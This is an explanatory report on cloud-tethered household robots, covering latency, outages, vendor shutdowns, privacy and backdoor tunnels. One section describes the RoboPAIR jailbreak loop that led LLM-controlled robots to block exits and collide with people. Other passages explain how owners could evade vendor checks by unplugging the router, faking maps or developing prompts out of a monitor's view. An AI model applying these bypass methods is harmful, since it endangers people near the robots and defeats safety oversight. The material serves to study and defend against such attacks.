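The 2026 card compares On-Device 2 only with its predecessor, so it doesn't show the current gap in capability between Google's local and larger models. That gap probably depends on the robot. Parada describes the larger Gemini Robotics 2 controlling whole humanoids, which walk, crouch and reach, and a five-fingered hand with 22 separately controlled movements. On-Device 2 struggles with robots that have many joints to control and with tasks unlike those in its training. Google evaluated it mainly on standing two-armed robots and treats the risks of mobile and whole-body robots as outside its scope. The owner of a humanoid would therefore lose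 more by disconnecting than the owner of two arms on a bench.

Most owners can't get On-Device 2, which is limited to trusted testers. Its results indicate what a robot can do without a server, but other owners need an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. The charts in Google's 2025 announcement include an earlier on-device model but don't name it, so its scores aren't evidence of what freely available models can do.

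The planner is probably easier to replace than the VLA. It produces steps in words or function calls, so it doesn't have to learn the proportions of a particular arm. The ABot-N0 planner also ran on a graphics card that an owner can buy. If the robot keeps its VLA on board, as in that design, the owner needs only a model that can break "clear the stove" into sensible steps. A poor planner would fail at long tasks but might manage a short harmful one.

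Replacing the vendor's model also removes any check that the vendor ran alongside it. Not every owner needs the skill to do this, because one capable developer could package a substitute and sell it or give it to others, as with DJI's no-fly zones. A vendor can give owners less reason to switch by keeping its served model well ahead of local ones, but its control weakens whenever local models catch up.

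### A remote model can still obey a harmful prompt

An owner who prefers the vendor's model can stay connected and try to prompt it into causing harm. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, showed that this worked well on the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot. A language model on OpenAI's servers turned spoken commands into the robot's movements. The researchers inferred that the model was GPT-3.5, partly because the robot consistently gave that name when asked.

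Their program, RoboPAIR, adapts an earlier attack on chatbots called PAIR. One language model writes a prompt and the robot's model responds. A judging model scores, from one to ten, how fully the response carries out the harmful request, and another scores whether the robot could run the resulting code. The first model uses both scores to improve the prompt, for up to ten rounds. The code score matters because PAIR often produced text about an action, or commands for functions the robot didn't have.

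The researchers chose seven harmful actions, including blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden area and walking into a person, and attempted each five times, for 35 attempts in all. On the Go2, an attempt counted as a success only if the robot physically carried out the action. They ran similar tests on the Clearpath Jackal with a GPT-4o planner, and on Nvidia's Dolphins, an open-weight driving model that produced driving plans without controlling a real car.

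| System | Where the weights were | Direct requests that worked | Requests with details left out that worked | RoboPAIR prompts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | OpenAI's servers | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal | OpenAI's servers | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Nvidia Dolphins | Public download | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The remote models were no harder to jailbreak than the downloadable one. The three systems differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but hosting a model on a server clearly gave no protection on its own against these prompts. It did prevent the Go2's owner from retraining the model to stop refusing, which the owner of an open-weight model could do, but the prompts were so effective that there was little reason to retrain it.

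Requests that leave out details are especially hard for a remote check to judge. After the Go2 refused a harmful instruction, the researchers asked for the same movements without describing the circumstances that made them dangerous. Walking forward and sitting down is harmless in most rooms, but it can be dangerous depending on what the robot is carrying and who is nearby. A model on a server has only the information that the robot and its user send it. If that information leaves out the danger, even a better-trained model would have no obvious reason to refuse.

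The Go2 also had a design fault that made a successful jailbreak more dangerous. Its remote language model could switch off the obstacle avoidance on the robot, and the researchers used this to make the robot collide with things in its path. A safer design would not give the model access to that switch.

These results are from 2024, on models that are now old. Newer plan checkers, such as RoboGuard and RuleGraph, stopped nearly all prompts of this kind in their developers' tests. A vendor could run such a checker on the server beside the planner, where the owner could not delete it or edit its rules.

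The vendor could also watch for repeated attempts and close the account making them, but this would catch clumsy attackers more often than careful ones. Robey and colleagues developed their Go2 prompts using OpenAI's service directly, then read the finished prompts to the robot. A vendor monitoring only the robot's requests would not have seen any of the earlier attempts.

Even a cloud checker that no prompt can fool relies on the robot for information about the room. An owner with root access to the robot can falsify that information before it leaves the house, just as the owner of a local checker can falsify its map.

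## What happens to the robot when the connection is slow, lost or shut down?

A robot that depends on a vendor's server reaches it over a network, which can be slow or fail. How much this matters depends on how soon the robot needs an answer. A robot has to make corrections within milliseconds to keep its balance or avoid a collision. It needs new movement commands every few tenths of a second to guide its arm towards a pan. It can wait several seconds for approval of a whole plan, because it can stand still in the meantime.

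### How long can a robot wait?

At 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, a robot covers about 0.4 m in 250 milliseconds (ms) and 4.5 m in 3 seconds.

The split VLA in *Gemini Robotics* has a delay of about 250 ms, even after its developers cut the response time of the cloud part from seconds to under 160 ms. The robot can keep moving during this delay because each response contains a batch of actions, called a chunk. It carries out 50 actions a second, so it completes about a dozen before a new response arrives.

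During those dozen actions, the robot works from an old picture. If a child reaches for the pan just after the camera took it, the robot can't react until the server's next answer arrives. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes this as a general problem with cloud-based control, because the server's answer fits the scene in the picture, which may have changed by the time the robot acts. Pausing for every answer reduces this mismatch but slows the robot down.

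A server can nevertheless be faster than the robot's own computer. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) estimates the delays for π0, a VLA with 2.7 billion parameters, using the speeds of chips and networks rather than measurements on robots. The last column converts each delay into the distance a robot covers at 1.5 m/s.

| Where the model runs | Connection | Estimated delay | Distance covered |
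|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's own computer | None | 52.6 ms | 8 cm |
| Nearby server | Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 1 cm |
| Nearby server | 5G | 27.8 ms | 4 cm |
| Nearby server | 4G | 73.0 ms | 11 cm |
| Cloud, good conditions | Wired | 23.4 ms | 4 cm |
| Cloud, poor conditions | 4G | 273.4 ms | 41 cm |

In these estimates, the server's data-centre chip runs the model in about 3 ms, which leaves time to send data over a good network. The server's advantage grows with the size of the model. For a version with 16.7 billion parameters, the robot's computer would produce about two answers a second and the data-centre chip about 40. *RoboECC* (2026) gives a similar reason for using a server: real-time control requires more than 30 actions a second, but unoptimised VLAs produce only three to five.

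These estimates are optimistic. When Jiang and colleagues compared their predictions with real software, the software ran at 73% to 83% of the predicted speed. The estimates are also based on a steady connection, and a home network can be much slower when other people are using it. For collision avoidance, occasional long delays matter more than the average, because a robot that usually reacts in 30 ms can still hit someone if it once takes a full second.

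Delay matters less when nothing around the robot is moving. *vla.cpp* (2026) describes an industrial arm controlled from other machines, with about 161 ms of network delay in some set-ups. It also tested ALOHA, a two-armed robot, with each chunk of actions held back by up to 2 seconds. The robot still succeeded in at least nine of ten attempts at each setting. Objects on a table usually stay where they are while a robot waits, so the main effect was probably a slower task. The test is weak evidence of how delay would affect a robot crossing a kitchen with a child in it, and ten attempts per setting are too few to reveal a small decline in success.

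Plan approval allows the longest delays. If each of RuleGraph's ten or more queries took a second, the robot would wait beside the stove for at least ten seconds before touching the pan. That delay would be tedious but rarely dangerous.

The server approves a plan using the information available at the time. If a child runs into the kitchen after the robot has set off, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 4.5 m in the 3 seconds a server might need to detect the child and respond. Collision avoidance therefore has to run on the robot, along with balance, whatever else the vendor runs on its servers.

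### How often is the server out of reach?

Suppose the robot needs both the owner's internet connection and the vendor's server, and each works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, both are working about 99.8% of the time (0.999 × 0.999), so the robot can't reach a working server for about 17.5 hours a year. With four equally reliable links, such as a router, an internet provider, a cloud host and the model service, the figure rises to about 35 hours.

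A household might hardly notice 17.5 hours of outages a year if they came as three minutes a day, but a single 17.5-hour outage would disable the robot from breakfast until after midnight.

The calculation also leaves out how many robots fail together. A broken onboard computer stops one robot, but when the vendor's server breaks, every robot that depends on it loses access at once. The network and the server also may not fail independently, because a storm or power cut can disrupt both, perhaps just when people most need the robots to behave well.

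### Should a robot carry on without its check?

The designers of a cloud-tethered robot have to decide in advance what it does when the server is unavailable. A fail-open robot keeps operating without the server's safety check, and a fail-closed robot stops or limits what it does.

If the robot fails open, meaning it keeps operating when it can't reach the cloud safety check, its owner can remove the check by unplugging the router. This is easier than deleting a checker on the robot because it takes no root access or knowledge of software. The vendor would see only that the robot had disconnected, as in an ordinary outage.

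A robot that fails closed stops during every outage. Anyone who jams its radio connection can also stop it, without breaking into the robot or the server. An owner with root access may still be able to rewrite the program that makes it stop, so a determined owner could escape the restriction while honest owners still lose the use of their robots during outages.

Designers have less choice about what a robot does in an outage when the server provides a capability. A robot with its planner in the cloud, for example, can't plan new tasks while disconnected. This is one reason for local models such as Gemini Robotics On-Device. If the server only gives permission, designers can make each permission last longer, like a lease, so that the robot can work through longer outages, but the owner then has longer to use it unchecked.

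Stopping can itself be dangerous. A robot with a stable wheeled base can brake and stand still, but a humanoid has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. If losing the server also cut power to its motors, the robot could fall on someone. The stove-clearing robot wouldn't fall, but it might stop in the middle of the kitchen with a hot pan at the height of a child's face.

It would be safer for the robot to put the pan on a heatproof surface, move out of the way and then stop. But the robot would have to plan and carry out these steps without the server. A vendor that wants its robots to stop safely therefore has to leave some planning ability on board, where the owner can access it.

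Driverless taxis provide the best record of what happens when many machines lose remote help at once. These cases show how a stop can harm other people, but not how well a tether controls owners, because the operators usually own the cars.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for their answer.

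Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they had no notable problems in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending staff far more requests for confirmation than usual and staff took longer to answer, so some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

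The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, almost two per car. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo says the total includes stops for other reasons, such as congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings went well.

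The failures still affected emergency services. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine headed to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that another car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and that emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times. In its filing, Waymo mentioned only two cases it knew of in which emergency workers had moved its cars by hand.

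Some cars also blocked one another. According to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote system treats each car separately.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. But in its filing, Waymo blames the backlog of requests and doesn't mention lost connections. The cars could apparently reach the remote staff, who couldn't answer every request in time. A cloud plan checker could develop a similar backlog if an emergency made thousands of robots submit new plans at once. A vendor can add computers faster than Waymo could add trained staff, but only if it has prepared for the surge.

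*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, says that Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants operators to have backup remote support for catastrophic failures. Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross more junctions without sending one. It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early on, when it had fewer cars, and it made the larger fleet more reliable by leaving more decisions to the cars.

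Some robotaxis get stranded for reasons other than remote support. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) reported that about a dozen Waymos got stuck in holiday traffic on 4 July 2026 and some ran out of battery.

### A hundred robotaxis stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan in central China. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) reports that police received the first calls at around 8:57 p.m. Some cars stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

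The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into traffic. Local media reported that a few stayed in their cars for nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries.

The cause remains unclear. The police gave a preliminary finding of system failure. One passenger said customer service had blamed a network fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), which adds that Baidu still hadn't explained the failure by September. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary from July, says the cars stopped because they lost their connection to Baidu's cloud, which triggered an automatic response meant to minimise risk. It also reports several rear-end collisions.

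If that commentary is right, the cars failed closed, and a response designed to make a single car safe put more than 100 in the way of other traffic. But the commentary cites no official finding, and a fault in software that all the cars shared could have looked the same to onlookers. It also mentions a draft Chinese standard that would require a car's own systems to handle a loss of communication.

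The failure lasted one evening, but Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day, and the service stayed off the city's roads for about four months. FintecDaily reports that customers could book cars again in August, but only in some outer districts, and customers in one of those waited a long time without getting a car. The authorities also stopped issuing robotaxi permits in China for several months and resumed in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026).

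### When the vendor closes the server for good

A vendor can also close its server permanently because it has run out of money or no longer wants to maintain an old product. Two companies did this to household robots in 2025, and the robots differed greatly in what they could still do afterward.

Embodied, an American company, sold Moxie, a small $799 companion robot for children that used a large language model in the cloud to hold conversations. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* reported that Embodied's financial problems would take the robot offline four years after its release. AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children* blamed the shutdown on the cost of running the language model and noted that Moxie wouldn't have even a limited standby mode. The robot would stop working even though its body, screen and microphone were intact.

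Embodied then released OpenMoxie, a program that replaces the company's cloud service with a server on the owner's home network. It announced in a notice to owners, *OpenMoxie Release*, that it would switch off its servers by 30 January 2025. To keep their robots working, owners had to install a final update and set up OpenMoxie themselves. Embodied had no support staff left and directed questions to a Reddit group.

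The release also moved control of Moxie from Embodied to whoever runs the home server, who can now choose how the robot talks to a child. AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort* explained that people could develop new features and change how the robot worked without using Embodied's servers. Embodied provided the software "as is", without further patches, and made owners responsible for operating it safely and legally. Its notice doesn't mention any replacement for the safeguards that had run on its servers.

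That is a reasonable outcome for most parents, who got back the use of an expensive robot and have more reason than anyone to keep its conversations suitable. But if a vendor had used its server to restrain the owner of a stronger robot, the same kind of release would give that owner control over the restraint. If the vendor released nothing, the robot would be useless unless its owner found another model to run it.

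Neato's robot vacuum cleaners lost less when their cloud service shut down. Vorwerk, the German company that owned Neato, closed the brand in 2023 and promised to keep its cloud running for five more years. On 6 October 2025, Vorwerk announced that it would shut the service down about three years early, according to heise online's *Vorwerk shuts down Neato cloud*. Engadget's *Shuttered robot vacuum maker Neato is ending cloud services sooner than planned* reported that Neato told customers it could no longer run the old systems safely under newer security and compliance requirements.

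After 18 November, owners could still start the vacuums by hand, but they lost the phone app, remote starts and cleaning schedules, according to Tech Edition's *Neato cloud shutdown leaves robot vacuums limited to manual operation* (2025). Vacuum Wars' *Neato ending cloud services* also lists stored maps, no-go zones and software updates among the losses.

A no-go zone is a simple safety rule that an owner might use to keep a robot vacuum away from a pet's water bowl or a tangle of cables. When the server shut down, the vacuums lost this rule but could still drive. In that respect they failed open, even though their owners had set the rule and wanted to keep it. The consequences are minor for a vacuum cleaner, but a heavier robot that lost a rule against entering the nursery could do much more damage. Without software updates, its vendor couldn't restore the rule or repair security flaws.

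Volunteers couldn't easily keep the vacuums working. Home Assistant, a free program for controlling household devices, already supported them, but it sent its commands through Neato's cloud. Home Assistant's *Neato cloud is about to be disabled* (2025) warned users that this connection would stop working too. Almost 4,700 people signed a petition asking Vorwerk to restore the service or at least release the source code. Vorwerk told heise online that it had considered releasing the code but couldn't do so at present because of intellectual property, devices still under warranty and overlaps with its other products. Even a vendor that wants to help can face such obstacles, because robot software often includes components licensed from other companies.

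Vorwerk later offered free replacements instead. According to Neato Robotics' *Vorwerk launches voluntary exchange program for Neato customers in Europe*, European customers who had bought their robot since May 2023 and had actively used the cloud features could exchange it for a current Vorwerk model.

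## What must a remote safety check see of the owner's home?

A remote server can check a plan only against the data the robot sends it. Suppose the owner points at something and tells the stove-clearing robot, "Put this on the stove." To check whether that is safe, the server needs data showing what the object is and what it is made of, whether a burner is on, what else is near the stove, and who is in the kitchen. If the robot has to fetch the object from another room, the server also needs the layout of the home. A cloud-tethered robot sends all of this information to the vendor.

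### Plan text, a labelled map or live video

The text of the plan reveals the least about the home, mainly what the owner wants done and when, but it is enough to catch some dangers. *MADRA* (2025) pairs unsafe household instructions with safe ones, such as putting a paper towel on a stove burner and turning on the burner, versus putting the towel on the kitchen counter. A language model can tell these apart without any information about the kitchen.

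Other instructions sound harmless and are dangerous only in a particular room. *HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of heating food in a microwave, which is hazardous if the container is metal. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes a robot about to water plants on a windowsill directly above a power strip. Scanning the instruction's text for dangerous objects doesn't solve this. *GuardianBench* (2026), a test in which a model judges an instruction together with a picture of the scene, sorts about 1,500 cases by the object the robot is to act on. Furniture and fixtures make up 20% of them, and sources of heat or ignition only 6%.

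A labelled map, like RoboGuard's semantic graph, adds the objects and their positions. The check can then apply rules such as one in *IS-Bench* (2025), which requires that nothing flammable is near a burner before the robot turns it on. But the map contains only what the robot's software has recorded. If it lists a "bowl" without its material, the check can't tell whether the bowl will melt. The software could record materials too, but Lu and colleagues argue that a crowded room has too many combinations of objects and actions for anyone to write rules for them all.

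Live video shows materials, clutter and people, but also faces, letters on the table, medicine packets and anything else in front of the camera. It can't show the inside of a closed cupboard or the temperature of a burner that has stopped glowing.

The table below applies the three inputs to "Put this on the stove". It assumes that the checker makes no mistakes with the information it receives.

| Danger | Plan text | Labelled map | Live video |
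|---|---|---|---|
| "This" is a paper towel | Caught if the plan names the object | Caught | Caught |
| "This" is a plastic bowl | Missed if the plan only says "bowl" | Caught if the map records materials | Usually caught |
| A dishcloth is lying beside the burner | Missed | Caught if the map is up to date | Caught if in view |
| A child is reaching for the stove | Missed | Caught if the map tracks people | Caught if in view |
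| The burner is hot but looks cold | Missed | Caught if a sensor reports the heat | Missed |

A map works better than video for the last danger because it can include readings from sensors other than cameras. Video is at least as good for the other dangers, but it exposes far more of the home.

### What a map without pictures gives away

If a robot sends a map instead of video, the pictures stay at home, but the map still describes the home. In *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, Xu and Ayday (2026) measured how much an outsider could infer from the maps that a robot might send to a planner or a cloud service. Using 120 simulated scenes, they trained programs to extract private information from the maps of some scenes and tested the programs on others.

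For navigation, they compared three maps. One gave the free floor space in real distances, another used rescaled coordinates, and the third recorded only which spaces connect. The robot reached its goal every time with each map, by equally efficient routes. The attacker then received a slightly altered copy of a map and had to pick the matching home from a collection. The attacker's first choice was right in 53.2% to 97.0% of cases, depending on the type of map.

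The map that recorded only connections had the least detail, yet it was easier to match than the one with rescaled coordinates. In a second set of 120 simulated houses, the map with rescaled coordinates was the easier of the two to match. So a vendor can't assume that a simpler map is more private. These tests don't establish that someone could recognise a real home from maps made on different days, because each altered map came from the same original.

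The researchers also checked whether their attacks were strong enough. Only seven of the 33 combinations of map and attack made adequate use of the information in the map, so they repeated the other 26 with attacks that used more of it. A vendor that tests its maps with weak attacks could easily overestimate how safe they are.

### What did the Unitree G1 send?

An owner who agrees to send a map may still not know what other data the robot sends. The best-documented dispute about this concerns the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot with cameras, microphones and a laser scanner. The G1 wasn't sending data for a safety check, but a tether would use the same kind of connection.

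In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) describes taking a G1 apart, examining its software and monitoring its network traffic. He founded Alias Robotics, a robot security company that used the study to promote its security software. On 9 September 2025, he recorded ten minutes of outgoing messages before the robot encrypted them. The robot was set to report its state every 300 seconds, in messages of about 4.5 kilobytes.

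The sample message in the study contains battery readings, the robot's orientation, joint positions and temperatures, a list of running programs, and processor and memory use. It contains no sound or pictures. According to the study, the robot connected to two servers in China within seconds of starting, and the owner was not asked for consent or offered a way to opt out.

The study's summary also lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmits. The evidence is indirect. Programs inside the robot were passing sound and video to one another, and the robot had software that could stream video to a cloud service. A shorter paper by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, lists the same audio, video and mapping channels but says the team's limited inspection "didn't allow us to confirm" their use for surveillance.

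The traffic figures don't settle it either, because they contradict each other. Mayoral-Vilches gives a rate of about 1.03 megabits per second to the main server, or 77 megabytes in ten minutes, but he gives the ten-minute total as 187,378 bytes, or about 2.5 kilobits per second. If the total is right, the connection was much too slow for continuous video, though it could have carried a few small photographs. The robot's chat program had a separate connection that could have carried conversations, but the shorter paper presents no captured conversation.

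Some press reports left out these distinctions. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* said that captured samples showed the robot sending audio and video. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) more carefully said that the data "could potentially include" audio and video.

Unitree responded on 29 September 2025 that its robots work offline by default and that customers have to authorise an internet connection, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). A connected robot may send basic information, such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country. Unitree denied collecting private or sensitive data without authorisation.

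Battery and joint readings fit the description "health status" fairly well, so the two sides may agree on much of what the recorded messages contained. They disagree about where the messages went, whether the owner had consented to them, and whether the robot sent anything more. The robot's configuration files list one server for China and a default one for other regions, but Mayoral-Vilches says both servers his robot contacted were in China. Alias Robotics' *Insecure Humanoids* (2025) claims the regular messages to China continued after Unitree's updates.

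No independent audit has settled the matter. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an article from CIIRC, an institute at the Czech Technical University, notes that most of the direct public evidence comes from these two papers and that nobody has replicated it at scale across software versions. A year after the original study, Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) still called the disagreement unresolved. CIIRC also warns against treating the undisputed data as harmless, because long records of a robot's movements can reveal its owner's routines and, indirectly, the layout of the building.

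The Swiss university ZHAW avoids the problem by keeping its G1 off the internet. In ZHAW's *How secure are robots?*, its robotics expert Jorge Peña Queralta points out that an unconnected robot can't send data. The owner of a cloud-tethered robot doesn't have the option of keeping it offline.

Switching off the home Wi-Fi may not stop a robot from sending data to its vendor. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a later paper with the same main title that covers consumer robots, describes a robot lawnmower with its own mobile internet connection, which the owner had no documented way to disable. The mower tried to upload files to its vendor more than 20 times in one session. It also stored camera images and over 456 megabytes of three-dimensional maps of the property, though the vendor didn't necessarily receive this data.

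### How pictures from Roomba tests reached strangers

In December 2022, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review's *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet* that images from robot vacuums had appeared in private social media groups. Test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 had taken them in 2020. iRobot sent such images to Scale AI, whose contract workers label pictures for training AI models, and some of those workers shared them online. iRobot said that the pictures came from modified development robots, not from any it had sold, and that the testers had agreed in writing to the recording.

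This happened without anyone breaking into a robot or a server. A vendor that uses video to check plans would have a similar reason to let people view the footage, since someone has to review whether the checker's approvals and refusals were right. Intruders are another risk, as the exposed conversations of the desktop robot Eilik and a flaw in DJI's Romo vacuum have shown.

### Ways to send less

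The robot can hide parts of the picture before sending it. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) describes a program that conceals chosen objects in a robot's camera stream while the robot moves. The paper reports that, in demonstrations on an indoor robot, a Jackal and a drone, the program protected privacy with formal guarantees and without compromising the robots' operation. For a safety check, the owner and vendor have to choose carefully what to hide. Concealing a laptop screen doesn't weaken the check, but if the program erases people, the server can't detect a child beside the stove. The robot could replace the child with an outline labelled "child", which is enough to apply a rule about hot objects.

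Sending a symbolic map removes the pictures, and Xu and Ayday measured how further cuts to the map affected privacy and performance. In one test, the robot sent coarser shapes of the obstacles around it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker's score for identifying the types of object fell from 0.704 to 0.556, while the score for detecting collisions fell from 1.000 to 0.950. In another test, the robot had to reach an object, and the map gave only the object's region, not its name. The attacker's score for identifying the object fell from 1.000 to 0.077, and the robot still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

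That second result doesn't carry over to safety checks, which most need the name that navigation can most easily do without. A robot can drive to a region even if the server has no information about what is there. But if the server receives the plan "move the object in region 4 to the burner", it can't determine whether the object is a pan or a paper towel.

The vendor can also delete the data once the server has made its decision. This limits what an intruder or a curious employee can find later. But the vendor still receives everything during the check, and the owner can't verify the deletion. Xu and Ayday designed their filter to work before the data leaves the robot because an exposure can't be undone. Deletion also makes it harder to investigate why the server approved a plan that went wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the pictures but keep the plan, the verdict and the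 rule behind it.

Ordinary encryption protects the data on its way to the server, but the server then decrypts it. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, but it is still far too slow for the large models that plan checkers use. Isolated processing, also called confidential computing, is more practical. The server decrypts the data only inside a protected part of its processor, which is designed to keep out even the people who run the server. The robot can require proof of which program is running there before it sends anything. The owner has to trust the chip's manufacturer and that program instead of the vendor's staff.

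Gong and colleagues found that earlier surveys of AI-driven robots had explored privacy less than security, which may help explain why so few of these methods have had their drawbacks for a safety check measured. CIIRC recommends a simpler solution for organisations: running the AI models on a separate computer on their own premises. The pictures then never leave the building, but the owner controls the computer and can delete the check.

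### Does a check that sees less also catch less?

An objection to all these methods is that a check with less information will miss more dangers. The lower collision score with coarser obstacle shapes is direct evidence of this. If the map left out the dishcloth on the stove, the check would approve a dangerous plan.

But most of what a camera records has nothing to do with the stove. The check would reach the same verdict without seeing the faces of the people in the kitchen, the letters on the table or the bedroom.

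Leaving out irrelevant parts of the image may also improve the safety check. Lu and colleagues found that models often miss a small danger in a crowded picture, such as metal cutlery on a plate, or flag every microwave as hazardous whatever is inside it. Their checker, HomeGuard, first marks the object the robot will handle and any nearby objects that could make this dangerous, then decides whether the action is safe. After training, it identified risks 30.58% and 41.7% more accurately than the two models it was built on, which have about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and it raised fewer false alarms. Some of the gain comes from the training, and the study didn't test sending less, since HomeGuard receives the whole picture. Still, the result suggests that a server could judge many plans from a few small parts of the image.

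If the owner says "Put this on the stove", the robot could send the server its plan and a map of the kitchen. If the map lists a bowl without its material, the server could request a picture of the bowl and the burner, cropped to exclude the rest of the room.

The weak point is the software on the robot that selects what is relevant. If it crops out the dishcloth as background, the server will approve the plan, though it might have detected the cloth in the full image. The vendor can reduce this risk by having the robot send everything within a fixed distance of the burner, but this gives the owner somewhat less privacy.

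An owner with root access can fake both a map and video, so the extra detail in video mainly helps to catch honest mistakes and harmful prompts. The owners who give up the most privacy are therefore those who don't modify their robots.

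## What have researchers found in manufacturers' remote-access tunnels?

A connection that sends a robot's data to the vendor can also carry commands back. Some manufacturers use such a connection, which engineers call a remote-access tunnel, to log in to robots they have already sold, usually to diagnose faults. Home routers normally block connections that start outside the home, so the robot contacts an outside server itself and keeps the connection open. Someone at the other end can then log in to the robot.

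Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, has found undisclosed tunnels, or backdoors, in the Unitree Go1, a robot dog he studied with Kevin Finisterre, and in yard robots made by Yarbo. A cloud tether would need a connection much like these tunnels.

### The tunnel in the Unitree Go1

The Go1 preceded the Go2, the model that Robey and colleagues jailbroke. CyberInsider's *Remote access backdoor discovered in Chinese robot dog Unitree Go1* lists prices from $2,500 to $8,500 for the Go1's three versions, which all have the same tunnel software. Universities use the Go1 for research, and the US Marine Corps tested an armed one in 2023, according to heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover*.

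When the Go1 starts, one of its onboard computers launches a program called CloudSail, which connects to a remote-access service of the same name if the robot is online. CloudSail is an ordinary commercial product for controlling equipment that is otherwise hard to reach over the internet. The problem described in *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from the Austin Hackers Association (AHA!), was that nothing supplied with the robot mentioned the tunnel, so owners had no opportunity to accept or refuse it.

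Unitree managed the tunnels with a secret key. Makris and Finisterre recovered a working copy of it, which let them list every connected Go1 with its internet address and open a tunnel to any that was switched on. Through the tunnel they reached the robot's control page and live camera pictures without a password. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reports that they confirmed this worked on each other's robots.

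To take full control, they also had to log in to the robot's computer. Unitree had shipped the robots with the same widely known username and password. If the owner hadn't changed them, anyone with the key could reprogram the robot and try to reach other devices on the same network. But some of the Go1's own programs relied on the password, and heise online warns that changing it might stop the robot from working properly.

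SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that 1,919 devices had connected to the service at some point, but only two were active when the researchers checked. A key holder could have reached any of the 1,919 while it was connected, and many of them would presumably have become reachable again if someone had switched them on with an internet connection. Most of the connections came from Chinese addresses, though CyberInsider also lists MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo.

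On 2 December 2023, someone publicly warned Unitree on Twitter about a suspected backdoor. Makris and Finisterre published their findings on 21 March 2025 and emailed Unitree the next day. On 23 March, two days after publication and almost 16 months after the original warning, Unitree cancelled the key without announcing it. AHA! then entered the flaw in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) as CVE-2025-2894.

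Cancelling the key locked out anyone who had a copy, but it left the CloudSail program on the robots. AHA! points out that Unitree could issue a new key at any time, so the group advises owners to disable the program. The Go1's tunnel was hidden from owners but not protected against them, so an owner who finds it and knows a little about Linux can disable it.

### How serious was it?

Published sources disagree about who runs CloudSail. AHA! attributes the service to a company called Oray, while SecurityWeek and CyberInsider name Zhexi Technology as its developer. AHA!'s own list of programs running on the Go1 shows CloudSail in a folder named "zhexi", so Zhexi probably developed it. Oray might operate or resell the service, but AHA! doesn't explain its role. Either way, Unitree's connection to the robot went through an outside company that the owner never chose.

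The severity scores also differ. AHA! gives a score of 6.1 out of 10, but its ratings for the individual factors produce 6.6 under the standard formula. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) gives 6.6 for the same ratings, so 6.1 looks like a mistake. Axios calls the flaw "critical", but a score of 6.6 is "medium", and "critical" starts at 9.

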